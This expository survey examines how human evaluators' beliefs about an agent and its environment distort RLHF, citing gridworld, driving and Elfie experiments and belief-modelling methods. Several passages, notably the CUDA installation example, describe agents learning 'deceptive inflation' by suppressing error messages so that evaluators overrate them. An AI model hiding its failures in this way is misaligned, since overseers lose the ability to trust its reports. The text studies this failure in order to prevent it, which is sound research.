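Dandekar and colleagues ask what labellers *should* believe about the agent. An ideal belief is one that would lead a labeller to label a fixed set of clip pairs in the way that produces the best trained agent. If labels are unlimited and free of errors, and the agent can learn any behaviour, labellers should assume that it will be perfect. They may need to allow for mistakes if the agent will keep making them.

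Suppose a labeller's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal belief by δ. If J is the trained agent's expected total reward, then

J(actual labels) ≥ J(ideal labels) − δ / (1 − γ)

The proof works because a wrong value does harm only if it changes which action the labeller ranks first. Overrating an action by δ can put it first only if its true value is less than δ below the best action's, so the agent loses less than δ each time it takes that action. Even if the agent takes an overrated action at every step, its total discounted loss is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), or δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and δ at 2, the loss can't exceed 20. The proof assumes that labels contain no random errors, that the agent obeys all of them, and that it learns each situation separately. In a neural network, a wrong label for one situation can also change behaviour in others.

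The bound can fail because the definition of an ideal belief includes wrong beliefs that still produce the right labels. Suppose the agent would always make the right move on the risky path. A labeller who expects it to err 49% of the time still prefers that path, so this belief counts as ideal. Another labeller expects it to err 51% of the time and prefers the safe path. With γ at 0.9, the two labellers value the risky action at 0.18 and −0.18, so δ is 0.36 and the bound allows a loss of 3.6. The real loss is 9, which is the payoff of 10 discounted by one step. However, Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as accurate, and the bound holds if δ measures the distance from the trained agent's true values, as their proof requires.

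Another problem is that their corollary for several errors replaces δ with the largest error, which leaves the bound at δ/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee (1994) proved the standard bound for agents that act on approximate values in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, and it is twice as large, 2δ/(1 − γ). It is doubled because a labeller may underrate the best action by δ and overrate a worse one by δ, so the worse action can rank first even if it is nearly 2δ behind.

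For example, suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes every day, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Given its actual driving ability, route A earns 1 a day and route B earns nothing. If the robot takes A on every later day, taking A today is worth 10 in total and taking B today is worth 9. A labeller who values A at 9.45 and B at 9.55 is off by only 0.55 on each, but prefers B. A robot that follows this label takes B every day and loses 10 compared with always taking A. This loss is above the corollary's limit of 5.5 but within the standard bound of 11.

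The smaller bound is correct when the trained agent will be perfect, because a labeller who knows the rewards and the environment can then only underrate it. But the theory is meant for imperfect agents, whose abilities a labeller can overrate in one place and underrate in another. The 2026 journal version adds a bound that weights each error by how often the trained agent reaches that situation, which shows that a mistaken belief about a street the car rarely uses does little harm. The new bound treats each situation as having only one wrong value, so the factor of two doesn't arise.

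### When the accurate belief was not the best one

Dandekar and colleagues tested agents with limited abilities in a simulated seven-by-seven grid, with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200 between the start and the goal. Each agent made a random move a fixed share of the time, however well it had learned. Simulated labellers compared clips from 100 random walks using the belief model. They knew the rewards, but could be wrong about the share of random moves. The table shows the average reward of the trained agents over 20 runs, with the best result for each agent in bold.

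| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The accurate belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. But for the agent that made 10% random moves, labellers who expected a perfect agent did clearly better than those who knew the truth (3.11 against 1.47, with margins of error below 0.2). For the agent that made 30% random moves, labellers who knew the truth did only slightly better than those who expected a perfect agent, and the margins of error overlap.

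A belief closer to the truth wasn't always better, either. For both of the clumsiest agents, expecting 10% random moves was the worst belief, worse even than expecting none. For the perfect agent, expecting 50% was much better than expecting 30%.

Dandekar and colleagues stress that labellers who assume perfection can lead a clumsy agent to walk along the cliffs. In their table, however, underrating a good agent lowered the reward even more. Expecting perfection from the 50% agent lowered its reward by 1.09 compared with the accurate belief, while expecting just 10% random moves from the perfect agent lowered its reward by 4.43. If all four agents were equally likely and labellers didn't know which one they were training, they would do best to assume perfection, with an average reward of −0.37. The other three beliefs average between −2.1 and −2.8. These results come from a single grid with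 one set of rewards, and the simulated labellers followed the belief model by design, so a human study was needed to test whether real people do anything similar.

### Videos of good and bad driving

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of a car that obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another group watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then gave preferences on 15 pairs of clips. Participants were told that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

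All the driving in these pairs was legal. In one pair, the car either stayed behind a slow driver or overtook safely and got further in the same time. Someone who trusts the car might prefer that it overtake, while someone who expects it to swerve might prefer that it wait. The clips contained no mistakes, so a labeller who judged only what was on the screen had no reason to consider the earlier video.

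After exclusions and some random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the bad driving gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). *Cliff's delta* was 0.31, which means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the bad driving is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answer than the less cautious one.

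Neither group differed detectably from the control group (p = 0.229 for bad driving and 0.847 for good driving). So the experiment shows that the two videos had different effects, but not whether the crash made people warier, the good driving reassured them, or both.

The exclusions make the result less certain. Dandekar and colleagues removed 113 of the 259 participants (44%), mostly to ensure that people were paying attention. To stay in the study, participants had to strongly prefer normal driving both to a crash and to running a red light, and say they were extremely confident. But someone who has just watched a car crash may condemn another crash more firmly, so the video could affect who passes the test. The groups would then no longer be comparable, despite random assignment. In the three groups, 46, 50 and 50 people passed. If the groups started at about the same size, they lost similar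 numbers of people, but they may still have lost different kinds of people.

A bigger concern is that the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, because the videos could change participants' confidence without changing their preferences. Suppose that 60% of all answers in both groups favour the cautious clip. People who saw good driving are extremely confident in 60% of their answers for each clip. People who saw bad driving are extremely confident in 80% of their cautious answers but only 40% of the others. Among the confident answers, the cautious share is then 60% in the first group and 75% in the second, so the filter creates a 15-point difference between groups with the same preferences.

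Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that low confidence in online studies often means a participant has rushed or lost interest. They also chose a cautious statistical test, which averages each participant's answers and assumes little about how they are distributed. They expect a less cautious test to strengthen the result. They may be right, but the choice of test doesn't address the effect of the filter. Comparing the groups on all their answers would check that effect most directly.

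Even if the difference is real, it may not come from beliefs about the car. A crash video could remind people how dangerous driving is and make them care more about safety with any driver. In the flight example's terms, it could change θ, what they want, as well as b. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe the replies made the car sound. Replies were more negative after the bad driving, which suggests that people's opinion of the car did change. But people who have just seen a car drift out of its lane might mention it even if they don't expect the car to drift after training. Showing another group the same crash with a human driver would help separate a lower opinion of the car from a general fear of accidents.

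### Telling labellers what the agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, such as a vehicle's unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest collecting labels in rounds and showing labellers clips of the latest version before each round. A single short video was enough to change answers in their study, and clips of the current agent are easy to make. They add that developers should choose clips that represent the agent's real behaviour. Otherwise, a developer could hide failures and steer labellers towards the answers it wants.

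The gridworld experiment gives some reason for caution about this advice, because labellers who knew that 10% of the agent's moves were random trained a worse agent than labellers who thought it was perfect. The current agent may also differ from the finished one. If an early version crashes often and the final one won't, labellers who have watched the crashes may train the agent to be too timid. Showing new clips in every round should reduce this problem, but the labels from early rounds will still reflect the early agent.

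People may also find representative clips harder to learn from than clips chosen to show a contrast. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested ways of showing people how an agent had changed after their feedback. Demonstrations that highlighted the contrast between the old and new behaviour helped people judge the change more accurately than other kinds did. They also countered people's default assumption that feedback always helps. But clips chosen for contrast are not a random sample of what the agent does. A developer could show random clips to indicate how often the agent fails, along with contrasting clips to show how it has changed.

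Another approach is to teach labellers how to compare clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to use either the return or the regret model. The return model still produced comparatively poor results when it learned from people trained to follow it. Training labellers to follow a rule therefore won't help much if the rule leaves out something important. The participants also learned the true reward function during training, which labellers in real projects don't know.

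### An elf on slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues changed what participants believed about the environment instead of the agent. Their 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, helped a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. On firm ground, the best route goes nearly straight, past the edges of the holes. On slippery ground, Elfie may slide into a hole from any neighbouring square, so it is better to keep away from the holes. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results whether the ground was slippery.

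Half of the participants saw maps with grass and half saw maps with ice. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route past the holes, and drew some routes of their own. They then received one of two messages at random, while the goal stayed the same. One message began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and said that the edges were completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs.

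After rating the risk again, participants gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and stopped Elfie by placing obstacles that forced a new plan from that point. For each kind, Shaheen and colleagues measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for firm ground.

They then used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the message's effect on the feedback passed through the belief about slipping. They measured how much the message changed the belief (a). They also compared participants who had received the same message but held different beliefs, to estimate how much the feedback changed with the belief (b). Multiplying a and b gives the *indirect effect*, the part that passes through the belief. The *direct effect* is the difference the message still makes between people with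 the same measured belief. The table compares the "stable ground" message with the "slippery" one, in standard deviations, so negative numbers mean a lower perceived risk or routes closer to those for firm ground.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Message's effect on belief (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of belief (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
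| 95% interval for indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to a large total effect, about one standard deviation on both grass and ice. About 56% of the effect on grass and about 33% of the effect on ice went through the measured belief.

The message was supposed to change only participants' beliefs about the ground, so the direct effect needs an explanation. Participants may have followed the message as an instruction, in which case part of the change came from the message itself rather than from their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose, but "BE CAREFUL!" still reads like an instruction. The rating may also have measured the belief poorly. Participants rated a single route past the holes on a five-point scale,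 so two people who both answered "4" may have had quite different risks in mind. With such a rough measure, some of the belief's influence shows up as a direct effect. If this is the main reason for the direct effect, beliefs matter more than the indirect effect suggests.

The estimate of the indirect effect could also be too high. The experiment randomized which message people received, but not how much they believed it. An anxious participant may rate slipping as more likely and also choose longer routes, without the rating causing the choice. Shaheen and colleagues adjusted for the ratings participants gave and the routes they chose before receiving the message, which should remove much of this bias but perhaps not all. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the messages changed people's feedback, and somewhat weaker evidence for how much of the change came through beliefs.

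Neither the direct effect nor the link between belief and feedback differed detectably between comparisons, corrections and stop commands, so the results give no reason to think that a developer can avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. Grass and ice did not clearly differ either, but the interval for the difference between their indirect effects runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the effect could be much larger on grass.

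A learner that ignores such beliefs may again mistake them for preferences. Shaheen and colleagues calculated their model routes using a penalty of 1 per step, a penalty of 100 for falling into a hole and, on slippery ground, a one-in-three chance of slipping from each edge square. Passing one edge square on slippery ground therefore carries an average penalty of about 33, so a detour of four extra steps is well worth taking. If the ground is actually firm, the learner may infer that the participant dislikes edges in themselves or prefers longer routes. An agent trained on this inferred reward would keep making detours even after everyone had learned that the ground was safe.

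Neither Shaheen and colleagues nor Dandekar and colleagues used the feedback they collected to infer a reward or train an agent, so how much the changes they measured in that feedback would distort an inferred reward is unknown. Shaheen and colleagues also used extreme messages, whereas misconceptions about a real road or kitchen are likely to be subtler. Letting people watch the agent might correct some of these misconceptions, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the agent try the route that would prove them wrong.

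The driving videos targeted beliefs about the agent's capability, and the messages about the ground targeted beliefs about dynamics. Neither study changed beliefs about what the agent knows, which could affect ratings just as easily. If a health chatbot asks a patient about allergies before suggesting a drug, a rater who thinks the chatbot has the patient's records may mark the question down as a waste of time, while a rater who knows it has no records may give the question the highest rating.

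## Correcting the inference by modelling what evaluators believe (2024 to 2026)

An AI system that had an accurate model of what a rater believed could account for those beliefs when interpreting the rating. Researchers have worked out how to do this mainly for cases where evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the everyday example of people who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read.

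In one of their worked cases, a software agent has to install a package called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or failed and hid the error.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working package is worth 10 to the evaluator, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −8, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. Attempts succeed half the time. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure behind a silent log, and so rates a silent log at −4.

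| What the agent does | Real average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | 1 | 3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −4 |

RLHF trains the agent to earn high ratings, so it learns to suppress errors. The evaluator is already fairly suspicious, but hiding errors stops benefiting the agent only when the evaluator thinks a log without error messages conceals a failure more than 62.5% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent makes evaluators overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, and earns higher ratings.

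An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different failure, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. Suppose attempts succeed only 10% of the time, so the agent should skip the installation, but the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Skipping earns a rating of −7.2, while a normal attempt earns −3.5. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

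They proved that at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF prefers a worse behaviour to the best one, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The proof rests on a simple sum:

average rating = real value + overestimate − underestimate

If evaluators rate a behaviour above the best one even though its real value is lower, they must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best one. Only an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves avoids this problem. An evaluator who knew that this agent always attempts the installation and suppresses errors would treat every silent log as a failure and rate it −8.

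### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

People who compare short clips also have beliefs about what would happen after each clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that a learner should estimate these beliefs along with the rewards. They score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ r(t) + V(final situation)

The sum is the reward within the clip, and V is the reward the person expects after it. V may be completely wrong, because the person may have false beliefs about the environment, how well the agent will act, or both.

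In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving to the left edge of a grid, away from the treasure. The person prefers this clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A learner that uses the regret model and the grid's true dynamics, without wraparound, will infer that the person likes the left edge. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to V instead.

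The learner can tell these explanations apart by comparing clips that end in the same place. V is then the same for both clips, so only the rewards within them affect the choice. A person would prefer the clip in which the robot spends longer at the left edge if they like the edge for its own sake, but not if they think it is a shortcut.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that any pair of r and V that reproduces all of a person's preferences between clips also gives the right preferences over long-run outcomes. The proof assumes the person expects the effects of each clip to wear off eventually. A labeller who thinks one wrong turn would wreck the car for good may not meet this condition.

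They also tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large number for a grid of 25 squares, even though the simulated people made choices exactly as the model assumes. Using clips that end in the same place sped up learning, especially when expectations about the future strongly affected people's choices.

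The method also works if people judge clips only by what happens in them, because V is then zero. But if they judge by regret, the method recovers their goals only when their beliefs about the environment are correct. V covers only what comes after the clip, so it doesn't help when the evaluator is wrong about the clip itself, as with the hidden error.

### From ratings back to values

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Forré, deals with such mistakes. It begins with the evaluator's *ontology*, the list of features they use to judge an AI system's behavior. In the installation example, suppose there are two features, "the package works" and "an error was hidden". (We can omit visible errors because the evaluator has no doubt about them.) The evaluator's values, θ, give each feature a number, in this case 10 and −8.

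A matrix Λ (capital lambda) lists the features each possible behaviour really has, and a matrix E lists the features the evaluator expects after each possible observation.

| | Package works | Error hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Λ: what really happened** | | |
| Success | 1 | 0 |
| No attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden failure | 0 | 1 |
| **E: what a wary evaluator believes** | | |
| Sees a success message | 1 | 0 |
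| Sees a silent log | 0 | 0.5 |
| **E: what a trusting evaluator believes** | | |
| Sees a success message | 1 | 0 |
| Sees a silent log | 0 | 0 |

The real value of each behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that feature's value. This is Λθ, where Λ holds the behaviours' actual features and θ holds the features' values. The ratings are Eθ, where E holds the features the evaluator believes the behaviours have. The learner's task is to infer Λθ from Eθ, with E and Λ known or assumed.

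The wary evaluator rates a success message at 10 and a silent log at −4. From these ratings, the learner can calculate exactly that a working package is worth 10 and a hidden error −8, because the evaluator treats a silent log as half a hidden error. It then applies these values to what really happened, scoring hidden errors at −8 and skipped installations at 0. An ordinary learner would score both at −4 because both produce a silent log.

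The trusting evaluator rates the success message at 10 and the silent log at 0. This evaluator never suspects a hidden error, so their ratings would be the same whatever value they placed on one, and we couldn't infer that value from even unlimited ratings.

In general, suppose two sets of values differ by x. They produce the same ratings if Ex = 0, and they lead to the same conclusions about real behaviour if Λx = 0. The remaining *ambiguity* consists of every Λx for which Ex = 0, excluding any x that the learner can rule out in advance. It vanishes when every change in values that leaves the ratings the same also leaves the conclusions about anything the AI system could do the same. For the trusting evaluator, x can be any change in the value of a hidden error. This would be harmless if the AI system had no way to hide errors. The developer could also remove the ambiguity by showing the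 evaluator the complete record of one hidden error, which would add the row (0, 1) to E.

The learner must also know E, at least roughly. Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But what counts as small depends on the evaluator. If the wary evaluator's suspicion is really 50% and the learner assumes 45%, it infers −8.9 instead of −8. If an evaluator's suspicion is really 2%, they rate the silent log at −0.16. A learner that assumes 7%, also an error of five percentage points, infers −2.3 instead of −8. It then ranks hidden failures above visible ones and trains the agent to hide them.

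### Models that only need to contain the right one

Nobody can write down an evaluator's exact list of features. Lang and Forré therefore introduce *covering* models, which may contain far more features than the person uses. A model with matrices Λ′ and E′ covers the true one if, for any values θ the person might have, some θ′ gives

Λ′θ′ = Λθ and E′θ′ = Eθ

Some setting θ′ of the larger model must reproduce both the real value of every behaviour and every rating. If the larger model also leaves no ambiguity, then any θ′ that fits the ratings gives the right value for every behaviour, because at least one θ′ that fits is correct and all the others must agree with it.

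Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the truth, but also more likely to leave ambiguity. Suppose the learner adds a third feature, "the log is silent", in case evaluators dislike silent logs. The wary evaluator's ratings now have at least two explanations. Hidden errors may be worth −8 and silent logs 0, or hidden errors 0 and silent logs −4. Under the second explanation, a hidden failure is worth −4 and a visible one −5, so the agent goes back to hiding errors. To rule out that explanation, the learner needs a rating of a silent log that the evaluator knows hides no error, perhaps because they had told the agent to skip CUDA. If they rate that log at 0, they don't mind silence in itself.

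Lang and Forré propose building covering models from *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Such a model already represents many features internally. It would represent what really happened, which supplies Λ′, and what the evaluator probably believes after seeing their part of it, which supplies E′. The learner would fit one set of values to the ratings using E′, then apply those values to Λ′. This can work only if everything the person cares about is a weighted sum of the foundation model's features. With thousands of features, removing the ambiguity would also require very varied ratings.

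Lang and Forré leave experiments to future work. In the closest test, from the 2024 paper, Lang and colleagues gave a learner the exact beliefs and choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation task. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four. The learner that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain.

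In the version that failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The learner could therefore infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the ratings, and it still chose to suppress errors. The two-feature model above avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a working package is worth the same either way. This assumption about the person seems reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't get assumptions of this kind from behaviour alone. Without good assumptions, allowing for beliefs can even make the results worse. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which some values that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

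*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a simpler method, which adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for what annotators know and how well they judge. Developers could add this adjustment to existing training methods without listing features or reconstructing what each annotator saw.

### Hedging in the flight example

A learner can also be unsure which belief model is right and give some probability to each. In the flight example, the assistant made its mistake because it assumed that no user thinks it knows about their dislike of overnight flights, when in fact 70% thought so. Suppose it gives even odds to these two possibilities, 0 and 0.7. Users who hate overnight flights (A-users) stay silent 10% of the time if the figure is 0 and 66% if it is 0.7, or 38% on average. The others always stay silent. Since the two groups are equally large,

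P(A | silence) = 0.38 / (0.38 + 1) = 28%

This is above the threshold of 1 in 6, so the assistant avoids the overnight flight. It would also do so with uneven odds, as long as the 0.7 model's probability was above about 18%.

If users know that the assistant is ignorant, this caution loses 1,000 for every 200 users, or about 9 per silent user. If 70% of users think the assistant knows, the same caution gains 4,600. When both possibilities are equally likely, it gains 1,800 on average.

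With these stakes, the literal reader, at 50%, makes the same choice as the hedging assistant, but the two can differ when the losses from the two mistakes are closer. Suppose a wrongly booked overnight flight causes a loss of 40 instead of 100, which raises the threshold for avoiding the flight to 1 in 3. The literal reader avoids it, while the hedging assistant, at 28%, books it. Compared with the literal reader, hedging reduces losses by 1,600 if users know that the assistant is ignorant, but increases them by 640 if 70% of users think it knows. Hedging still uses some of the information in the silence, which the literal reader ignores.

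An assistant that hedges can also learn which model is right. It should expect 55% of users to stay silent if the figure is 0 and 83% if it is 0.7. If 16 of the first 20 users stay silent, the probability of the 0.7 model rises from 50% to about 94%. But this works only if the assistant is right that half of all users hate overnight flights. If only 19% hate them and everyone knows the assistant is ignorant, 83% of users will also stay silent. To tell these explanations apart, the assistant needs other evidence, such as how many people complain after it books them an overnight flight.

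### Whether language models can represent a false belief

To supply the evaluator's beliefs, a foundation model must represent false beliefs even when it has the correct information. The KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) benchmark tests a similar ability with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. James Zou, who led the research with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The right answer is 10%, but ChatGPT would instead explain that this is a myth.

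Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in *Belief in the Machine*. When users stated a belief of their own, the models correctly confirmed that the user held it 92.1% of the time if the belief was true and 54.4% if it was false. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and that of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models did only slightly better on average. Their accuracy dropped by 34.3%, compared with 38.6% for models from before May 2024, according to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact*.

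These results are weaker evidence against Lang and Forré's proposal than they appear. When the false belief belonged to a third person instead of the user, the models in the 2024 study answered correctly 80.7% of the time. So they could often represent a false belief, and part of the problem was probably that they corrected the user instead of answering the question. A learner would treat the evaluator as a third person and use the model's internal representations rather than its replies. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

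In another way, KaBLE is too easy, because its questions state the belief outright. To model an evaluator, a system has to infer what they believe from what they saw, and evaluators who see the same log may believe different things. Zou warns that a model that builds a profile of its user may fall back on stereotypes. For example, it might assume that an older evaluator doesn't suspect hidden errors.

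A model that has seen the complete record could also overestimate how much of it the evaluator knows, which would itself be a curse of knowledge. Suppose the agent hid a failure and the wary evaluator, who is 50% suspicious, rated the silent log at −4. If the foundation model assumes that the evaluator knew about the failure, the learner concludes that a hidden failure is worth −4, which is better than a visible one at −5. The learner wrongly ranks the hidden failure higher whenever the model estimates the evaluator's suspicion at above 80%, and the agent then learns to hide its errors.

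## Learners that show people what they have understood (2017 to 2026)

The methods in the last section try to allow for people's beliefs without changing them. A designer can also try to correct the beliefs, so that people supply the information the system lacks. For example, the designer can tell labellers what an agent can't do, or match a chatbot's wording to its confidence. Some researchers have built learners that correct people's beliefs as they learn, through their own movements, questions and comments.

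In the flight example, correcting users' beliefs about what the assistant knows can achieve more than correcting the assistant's inference. When 70% of users think the assistant knows about their dislike of overnight flights, the best an assistant with an accurate human model can do is avoid these flights for silent users, which loses 2,000 for every 200 users. If it first convinced everyone that it doesn't know, most users who hate overnight flights would say so, and it could book them for the silent users and lose only 1,000. But if more than one user in eight still thought the assistant knew, it would still have to avoid overnight flights for silent users, and telling users that it doesn't know would gain nothing.

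### Behaviour that reveals an objective

Dragan describes robots that model a person as watching their behaviour and inferring their objective by Bayes' rule. The robot then picks the behaviour that will make its real objective seem most probable to that person. In one study, a robot arm reaching for the object on the right swung further to the right than it needed to, and people recognised its goal sooner.

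A passenger learns little about a self-driving car's style when it changes lanes on an empty road, since an aggressive car and a cautious one would do the same. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, had a program search 21,216 simulated highway situations for those that revealed the most about the car's objective. A perfect reasoner needed only one example, because only the true objective produced exactly that path. People can't tell a perfect path from a nearly perfect one, so the researchers also tried models of a less exact observer. In the most successful model, the observer rules out an objective only if it would have produced a clearly different path.

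Participants saw the chosen examples and then picked the car's likely path in six new situations. The analysis included 161 people across all the models. People who saw the examples chosen for the less exact observer did better than those who saw the single "perfect" example (p = 0.025), although the researchers had selected this model because it did best of five. Its examples were not significantly better than random situations (p = 0.23).

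This seems to be because people generalised too far. Those who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. When Huang and colleagues added examples of every manoeuvre, their method narrowly beat showing random situations (p = 0.049, before any correction for multiple comparisons). Even though every example showed the car's real behaviour, a poor selection left people with a false belief about it.

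### Questions that reveal what a robot has learned

A robot that is still learning also has to show what it hasn't learned yet. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes and knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows a person two movements and asks which is better. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that ends somewhere else. The person will reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't know where the dishes go.

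In their model, z lists what the robot would do on average for each feature of the task, and how unsure it is. The person expects questions that match z:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the features in question Q. Suppose the robot's distance from the stack is 0 with a spread of 0, and its carrying height is 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. The misleading question shows distances of 0 and 1 and heights of 0 and 1, so every average and spread is 0.5. The squared gap from the robot's real z is 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.54. A robot unsure about both features would match the question exactly, so the question makes that explanation exp(0.54), or 1.7, times as likely relative to the truth. After three such questions the factor is 5.

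Habibian and colleagues therefore score each question by

information gained + λ × b_H(z\*)

where b_H(z\*) is the probability the person gives to what the robot has really learned, and λ sets how much this matters. A good compromise shows two paths that both end at the stack, one low throughout and the other high at first. As the robot learns more, its questions have less left to find out, and the second term takes over.

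In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned, and they correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, once with questions chosen only to inform the robot and once with questions chosen both to inform it and to reveal what it had learned. They rated the final behaviour about equally (p = 0.233) but found the second kind of question easier and more revealing (p < 0.01). The reported statistics suggest that the analysis counted repeated ratings from the same ten people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

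The last study, with ten new people, measured how they used the information. They could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. People stopped after about six of the compromise questions but answered all twelve of the informative ones. They underrated the learner, so they spent more time teaching than they needed to, but this didn't distort what it learned.

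Showing people what a robot has understood may also work less well than telling them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who demonstrates to a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop, at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, then says which one it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

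Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the behaviour the robot learned rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and fell by 0.016 when it first acted out what it had learned. The gain was small and depended on a learning rule that used the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature. The robot also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it in advance. Still, watching the robot's mistakes apparently didn't help people see what to correct.

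### A learner that models what its teacher thinks it knows

Unlike the robots above, the learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) checks whether the person teaching it has a false belief before trying to correct one. It has a *second-order theory of mind*, meaning that it estimates what the teacher believes about the learner's beliefs.

The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a secret rule, and the learner has to work out the rule. Cards differ in four features (colour, fill, number and shape), each with three values. A rule uses one feature and assigns one of its values to each bin, for example red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2. Cards with the third value, in this case green, can go in either bin. The learner comments after each card, and the teacher ends the session when sure that the learner knows the rule. If the learner doesn't know it, the session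 continues.

The green cards make teaching hard. If the learner rules out only what the cards contradict, three colour rules still fit after a red card in bin 1 and a blue card in bin 2: red and blue, green and blue, or red and green. Eliminating the last two takes at least one green card in each bin, so a teacher who sorts only red and blue cards can never teach the rule, however many they use.

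Callaghan and colleagues expected teachers to make this mistake because of two biases. Under the *representativeness heuristic*, people judge by resemblance. Red and blue cards look like the rule, so they seem the most instructive, which distorts what the teacher thinks the learner infers from a card. Under *confirmation bias*, people look for what fits their expectations, so the teacher expects comments about red and blue and may misinterpret the comments they get. The learner keeps several models of the teacher, each with a different strength of the resemblance bias, and gives more weight to those that predicted the cards the teacher chose.

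The learner can make two kinds of statement. A *confidence statement* begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names part of a possible rule, which the learner chooses so that the teacher's response will tell it as much as possible. An *understanding statement* refers to what the teacher seems to be trying to teach. The learner adds one when its beliefs differ by more than a threshold from the beliefs it thinks the teacher attributes to it.

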